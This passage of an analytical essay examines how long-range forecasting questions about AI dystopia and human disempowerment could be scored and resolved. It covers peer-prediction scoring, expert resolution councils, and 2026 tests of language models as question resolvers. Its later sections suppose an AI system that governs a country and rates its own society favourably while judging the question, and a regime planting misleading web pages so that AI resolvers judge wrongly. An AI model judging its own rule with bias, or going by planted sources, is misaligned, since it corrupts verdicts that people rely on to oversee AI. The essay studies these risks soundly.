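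The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For some questions, they also asked participants to predict their peers' forecasts and rewarded accurate predictions. Unlike in pure reciprocal scoring, participants could report their own beliefs separately from what they thought others believed.

The superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst put it at 7%. Among the experts, the best put it at 1.1% and the worst at 32%. This doesn't show that the lower figures are right, because the forecasters were scored on how well they predicted each other rather than the outcome.

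People with typical opinions have an advantage when forecasters are scored on how well they predict the group's median. Suppose the median is 1%. Someone who believes 1% and assumes that others think alike will predict it perfectly without any special insight. Someone who believes 20% might realise that most people are less worried, guess 5%, and still get a bad score. The scores would be the same whatever the true risk is, so people with high forecasts would tend to get bad peer scores even if their forecasts were correct.

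A better argument for giving the low figures some weight is that careful people may be good both at understanding their peers and at forecasting the world. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 questions to distinguish skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and scores based on other people's forecasts could identify the skilled ones sooner. If that works for questions that resolve within months, it is a modest reason to trust good peer-predictors on longer ones. But nobody can yet check whether the same skill helps people forecast extinction by 2100.

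The choice of panel also matters a great deal, because this kind of scoring rewards answers near the panel's median. By the end of the tournament, the superforecasters gave a median probability of 4%, and the domain experts 10.25%, that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The choice would matter even more for extinction, since Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk from new biological dangers 140 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts do.

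### Shared errors and shared readings

The main objection to all these methods is that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. They may have read the same mistaken paper or underestimated the same pandemic. They may also settle on a conventional reading of the question because they expect everyone else to use it.

Suppose a panel is asked how likely "dystopia" is by 2100, and every member thinks there is a 5% chance of violent, totalitarian rule and a 40% chance of a prosperous society in which people have lost their influence. They will all say 5% if they expect the others to think of police states, but something over 40% if they expect the others to include comfortable disempowerment. In either case the panel would largely agree and could pay out its prizes without a dispute. A forecaster who thought hard about the concept and reached an unusual reading would lose money by using it.

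Proponents can reply that forecasters who know the other group is accurate have no reason to copy a bias that group probably doesn't have. *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that this requires common knowledge: the forecasters must be good, know that the others are good, and know that the others know it. Superforecasters come as close to this as anyone, because their records are public. The reply is fairly strong for shared factual errors on near-term questions, but it weakens as the resolution date gets further away, because the records come from questions that resolved quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, notes that AGI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts with which to measure accuracy.

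In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues present peer scores as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, not a replacement for them where the outcome is known. They would also use peer scores to judge explanations and ways of reducing risk. Without peer scores, forecasts about 2100 would often go unscored, and the unscored group did worst in the 2021 experiment.

This reply doesn't address the possibility that forecasters all misread the question in the same way. A perfect record on elections and oil prices doesn't help establish what "dystopia" means, because those questions never required forecasters to choose between interpretations. Paying forecasters in 2026 rather than 2100 avoids a later argument over vague wording, but the forecast is still vague.

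One variant could at least make clear which definition of dystopia is being used. Karger and colleagues describe a proposal by Scoblic and others to identify four schools of thought about China and score forecasters on how well they predict each one. An organiser could do something similar for dystopia by giving three panels different definitions, based on state terror, human control of government and living standards. Forecasters would predict each panel separately, so they could no longer win by guessing which meaning the others had in mind.

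The three panels would probably produce very different numbers, and no scoring rule could determine which was the probability of dystopia. Members of each panel would also disagree with each other. Sarma and colleagues report that experts with similar training often reach very different conclusions about AI even when they use the same definitions and information. Peer scoring is better suited to disagreement within a panel, because the forecasters would at least be arguing about the same event.

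## Leaving the verdict to a panel or an AI system

Panels that define dystopia differently would give different answers. A question writer who wants a single answer can name a judge, such as a group of experts or a language model, to decide what the word covers when the question resolves. Researchers have tried both kinds of judge, but on much easier questions than dystopia.

### A council for questions without a source

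*AI safety forecasting questions* (Sempere, 2023), a list written for the funder Open Philanthropy, leaves many answers to a "resolution council". The council would estimate, for instance, what share of GDP went to salaries in 2100, or how much the Chinese government had spent on training AI models by 2040, a figure China may never publish. For a question on whether anyone will have predicted a large AI system's misbehaviour purely from its internal workings, the council would decide which methods qualify. Sempere notes that this works only if the members are willing to make the effort to reach a judgement.

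One such council has existed, at least in a beta version. Its members were researchers with technical expertise in AI, who volunteered to judge questions for any forecasting project that asked. An organisation called Parallel Forecast managed the requests. The council offered to decide four things:

- what would have happened if someone had run a particular experiment;
- how results on an abandoned benchmark compare with results on its replacement;
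- what a loose technical term covers;
- how plausible a research plan looks to the judges a few years from now.

The founders illustrated the first with a forecast made in 2000 that by 2020 a program could become superhuman at the board game Othello just by playing against itself. The technology of 2020 was very probably good enough, but nobody had bothered to build the program, so a strict resolver would have to judge the forecast wrong. A council could instead consider what would have happened if someone had tried.

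The question of how judges will view a research plan is the closest of these to a question about dystopia. The founders thought such questions needed carefully chosen judges, whose opinions would generally be harder to predict than the matter they were judging. Otherwise, forecasters would do better to study the judges than the matter itself.

The council had no maximum size. The founders planned to add members and suggested drawing judges at random for each verdict, so one member's death or retirement would matter little. But they did not say who would choose new members after they were gone. A council ruling in 2100 would probably have replaced all its original members, and whoever appointed the members serving then would have a lot of influence over the verdict.

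Experts also can't resolve a question if the evidence doesn't exist. One question on Sempere's list is how much risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover would come from the first training run ten times the size of GPT-4's. A council could give a number, but Sempere concedes that this rather defeats the point, because the members wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

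An organiser can also ask for forecasts of a panel's future verdict. For example, they might ask a panel of experts how likely it is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and get a median answer of 80%.

The 80% is a forecast of the panel's verdict, so it depends on how capable AI becomes and on what the panellists are willing to call AGI. Someone certain that AGI would exist by 2060 could still answer 80% if they thought there was a one-in-five chance that most panellists would never acknowledge it.

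Under Metaculus' *Question Checklist*, a question shouldn't depend on a person or group saying particular words, unless the words are formal or well-defined terms. The organiser could define AGI strictly, for instance as AI that does every office job better than most people who do it for a living, but occupations change. If nobody has worked as a translator since 2050, a panel in 2090 will have to guess how good a human translator would have been.

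A change in the panel's membership could also change the answer. Suppose that 46 of 100 panellists think AGI exists and 54 don't. If five of the doubters retire and believers replace them, a majority of 51 will think AGI exists, even though AI is no more capable than before.

This matters more because a single majority at any time before 2100 is enough. Suppose the organiser drew a new panel of 100 every year from a profession in which 45% of people thought AGI existed. In any one year there would be about a 13.4% chance that at least 51 of the 100 thought so. The chance of this happening at least once in ten years is

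1 − 0.866¹⁰ ≈ 0.76

or 76%, even though most of the profession disagreed throughout. A rule that required a majority in two consecutive years would cut this to about 14%.

A panel deciding whether AI had disempowered humanity would have the same problems, and a vaguer term to apply. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, reports that the forecaster Misha Yagudin knew of at least five ways to operationalise "human-level AGI". Combining the answers to several overlapping questions into an index usually captures a vague idea better than any single question does, but Sempere thinks that "disempowering humanity" would remain very ambiguous even then.

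### Tests of language models

Ozzie Gooen, in *My current claims and cruxes on LLM forecasting*, suggests that standardised procedures built on language models could resolve subjective questions. A model costs little to use, remains available after human judges retire, and can answer the same question many times under the same instructions. Researchers published three tests of models as resolvers in 2026, all on questions about recent events.

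Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, had five models judge 259 Polymarket markets whose outcomes users had disputed, and compared their answers with the results under UMA, Polymarket's system of token-holder votes. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three models settle 1,189 Kalshi questions, separately and after a debate. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a system that writes forecasting questions and resolves them a few months later. It produced 1,499 questions, and an expert forecaster checked its verdicts on 100 of them.

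| Test | What counted as correct | Result | Always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | UMA's outcome | 71% to 90%, depending on the model | No figure |
| Kota | Kalshi's outcome | 83% for the best combination of models | 59% |
| Bosse and colleagues | One expert's verdict | 96% | About 71% |

The last column matters because most forecasting questions resolve no, so a resolver that always answered no could still look fairly accurate. Wen and colleagues don't report how many of their markets resolved no. If 70% did, the weakest of their five models was barely more accurate than answering no every time. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with UMA 90% of the time, which is probably well above what that strategy would score.

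But UMA's voters are sometimes wrong. A correct answer that Ukraine had not accepted the US mineral deal would have been scored as an error. Wen and colleagues also told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but nothing else prevented a model from finding a news story about the result. Their 90% therefore measures agreement with the voters, and access to such stories may have raised it.

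The expert's check by Bosse and colleagues comes closer to testing whether the verdicts are correct. It found four errors in 100 verdicts: one yes that should have been a no, one no that should have been a yes, and two questions that the system answered but should have annulled. From this, they estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, just within the limit of about 15 minutes in Metaculus' *Question Writing*.

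Bosse and colleagues also estimate that 3.9% of the system's questions need to be annulled, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The interval for the 3.9% runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the difference could be chance. It could also reflect differences between the two sets of questions. Outside forecasters rated 149 of the system's questions and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Bosse and colleagues work for FutureSearch, which built the system. Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, was less impressed by frontier models' attempts at writing questions, but he writes questions for a living, so he also has an interest in the outcome.

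### How the models go wrong

Many of the errors Kota describes came from treating missing evidence as a no. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 before 2026. It did, but the search returned only old forecasts, and all three models concluded that the index had never reached that level. They also decided that the actor Glen Powell hadn't hosted *Saturday Night Live*, because the articles they received didn't mention him.

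This tendency would be dangerous in a resolver for questions about tyranny. A government that censored reports of its abuses would leave the same gap in the evidence, and the models would probably resolve the question as if the abuses hadn't happened. Kota's models had to answer yes or no, and he proposes letting them abstain. A UMA bot can already return "too early".

Letting a resolver abstain may not be enough. The system built by Bosse and colleagues could annul questions, but it annulled only one of the three in the sample that should have been annulled. The required data were unavailable for all three, in one case because a US government shutdown had halted their collection. The system used three copies of Gemini 3 Pro and consulted Opus 4.5 when they disagreed. The Gemini copies alone would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions. By 2100, many of the sources that a question names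 will have disappeared, so a resolver that rarely annuls would often be guessing.

Adding more models helped Kota only slightly. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4% of the time. If three models this accurate erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. But the models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong in 77% of cases.

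Agreement between models is still useful for deciding which questions to send to a person. All three models agreed and were confident on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. Checking for disagreement wouldn't catch every mistake, because the models were unanimous on 114 of the 203 questions that the simple majority vote got wrong.

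The models did worse when they debated, with a final accuracy of 76%. Kota's figures don't support his explanation that confident but mistaken models talked the others out of correct answers. The debate changed only 88 individual answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Even when all three models agreed before any debate, they were right only 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the test without debate. The two procedures should have been identical up to that point, so something else probably went wrong. The OpenAI model named in the paper's text also differs from the one in its tables.

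Wen and colleagues tested whether models could predict disputes by giving four of them the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to disputes, and asking which markets those were. The best model was right 57% of the time, and two were right less than half the time. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from events and not from the wording of the rules. The result could also mean that the models can't tell which wording people will argue about.

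### Looking up a fact and judging a society

All three tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may well make fewer mistakes about facts such as share prices and television hosts. Greater accuracy would help settle the factual parts of a long-range question, such as labour's share of income in 2100, but it's much less clear that it would help in judging whether a society counts as a "dystopia".

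Even on short-range questions, accuracy depended on the subject. Kota's best combination was right on 93% of the questions about sport, 79% of those about politics and 58% of those about companies. Kota could count the errors because Kalshi had already settled every question. There is no such record for dystopia, so if two models gave opposite answers about the test society, with its fair elections and an AI administration that nobody can overrule, a researcher wouldn't know which answer to mark as wrong.

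The system built by Bosse and colleagues would probably filter out a dystopia question. It wrote 14,073 questions and kept 1,499 after removing duplicates and any that its checkers found insufficiently clear, interesting or easy to resolve. To pass, a question needed the top rating for clarity and a "very certainly yes" on whether an AI agent could resolve it. The 96% accuracy therefore applies to questions chosen for being easy to resolve.

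A model can answer consistently without being accurate. In the test by Wen and colleagues, Qwen Max gave a stable answer on 96% of the markets when asked three times. A model could judge dystopia just as consistently by repeating one debatable reading of the word.

Researchers could find out how a resolver interprets "dystopia" by describing a few dozen invented societies, asking models and people which are dystopias, and publishing the answers. The answers wouldn't show who was right, but forecasters would learn which borderline cases a resolver counts as dystopias. This helps only if the same resolver is still in use when the question comes due.

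A question writer who wants an AI resolver must therefore choose between a current model and a future one. A current model, stored with fixed instructions, would apply the same interpretation of "dystopia" in 2100, and forecasters could test it today. But its only information about the intervening 74 years would be what someone chose to give it. The best model of 2100 would be much better informed about its own time, but forecasters in 2026 can't test how it would interpret the word, and its developer, or whoever regulates the developer, would have trained it in the meantime.

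### When the resolver lives under the regime

One trader joked that an AI dystopia would force the market to resolve as "Singularia", the world of benevolent AI gods. The trader had noticed a conflict of interest. If the event happens, the party being judged may control whoever resolves the question, whether that is the site's administrators, a panel of experts or a language model.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI dystopia by 2100, and that in 70% of dystopias the regime would make the resolver answer no. Suppose also that in futures without a dystopia, the resolver would mistakenly declare one 2% of the time. The chance of a yes verdict is then

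0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.048

A forecaster who wanted a good score should say 4.8%, less than half of what they believed about dystopia. The verdict wouldn't tell an outsider much either. After a no, the probability that a dystopia had happened anyway would be

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 0.074

or 7.4%, not much below the 10% that the outsider started with.

The 70% is only an illustration, and the true share would depend on the kind of dystopia. A worldwide police state would almost certainly control the resolver, while a society with mass unemployment and a free press probably wouldn't. Forecasts of the verdict therefore leave out the worst futures more than the mild ones.

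An AI resolver might be even less independent of the party being judged. In a country run by AI, the system that settled the question could be the one in charge, or another version of the same model. Isaac King's future poll would explicitly include superintelligences among its experts. A system that ran the country could give a biased verdict without lying, because training that led it to organise society in a certain way would probably also lead it to rate that society highly.

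A regime could also control what the resolver reads without tampering with the resolver itself. Kota points out that misleading pages planted on the web would reach all three of his models, because they shared a search engine. People can be influenced in the same way. A panellist born in 2060 under an AI administration might sincerely report that life was good and that nobody sensible would want to overrule the machines. It would be hard to tell whether this verdict was corrupted or just a different opinion.

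### Ways to protect the verdict

Specific criteria, written in advance, leave a resolver less room to please a government. But a question's wording can miss its purpose, which *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls misalignment. A substitute measure is fine if it is closely tied to what people care about. Credible press reports, for example, are a good guide to who won a presidential election but would be a poor guide to whether a country was still free. A regime could also publish false statistics, or meet every listed condition while taking control in a way that the question's author hadn't imagined. Barnett lets the resolver of his question about imagined visitors correct flawed criteria, which deals with this last problem by restoring the discretion that the criteria were meant to remove.

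Several resolvers in different countries would be harder to control than one, but only up to a point. Suppose a question goes to three resolvers, and in a dystopia each has an independent 30% chance of falling under the regime's control. The chance that the regime controls a majority is 21.6%, so three are safer than one. If the chance for each is 70%, however, the regime controls a majority with a probability of

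3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784

and one resolver would have been safer. The question could instead resolve yes if any of the three says yes. The regime would then have to control all three, which has a probability of 34.3%. But if each has a 2% chance of wrongly declaring a dystopia, the chance of a false alarm rises from 2% to 5.9%. These figures also assume independence, and a world government would make the three resolvers anything but independent.

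Question writers could also guard against the panel disappearing by requiring it to publish a verdict every year and counting a missing verdict as a yes. This would catch a regime that shut the panel down, but not one that kept it open and wrote its reports. The question would also resolve yes if the panel simply ran out of money.

Earlier settlement dates avoid much of the conflict of interest, because the resolver can answer while people are still free to speak. They also help with payment. Sempere observes that a reward is worth less to someone who is already unimaginably rich, which gives forecasters a reason to bet against a future of unimaginable wealth. Forecasters who are paid in 2030 have no such reason. But if a panel reported every five years and the world became a dystopia in 2063, the panel would honestly answer no in 2060, and nobody could rely on its answer in 2065.

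Forecasts on a near-term question may also change the outcome. If forecasters reported a high risk of disempowerment and governments acted on the warning, disempowerment might never happen and the forecast would look wrong. The question could instead ask for the probability of disempowerment if nobody acts, but once governments have acted, no resolver can observe what would have happened otherwise.
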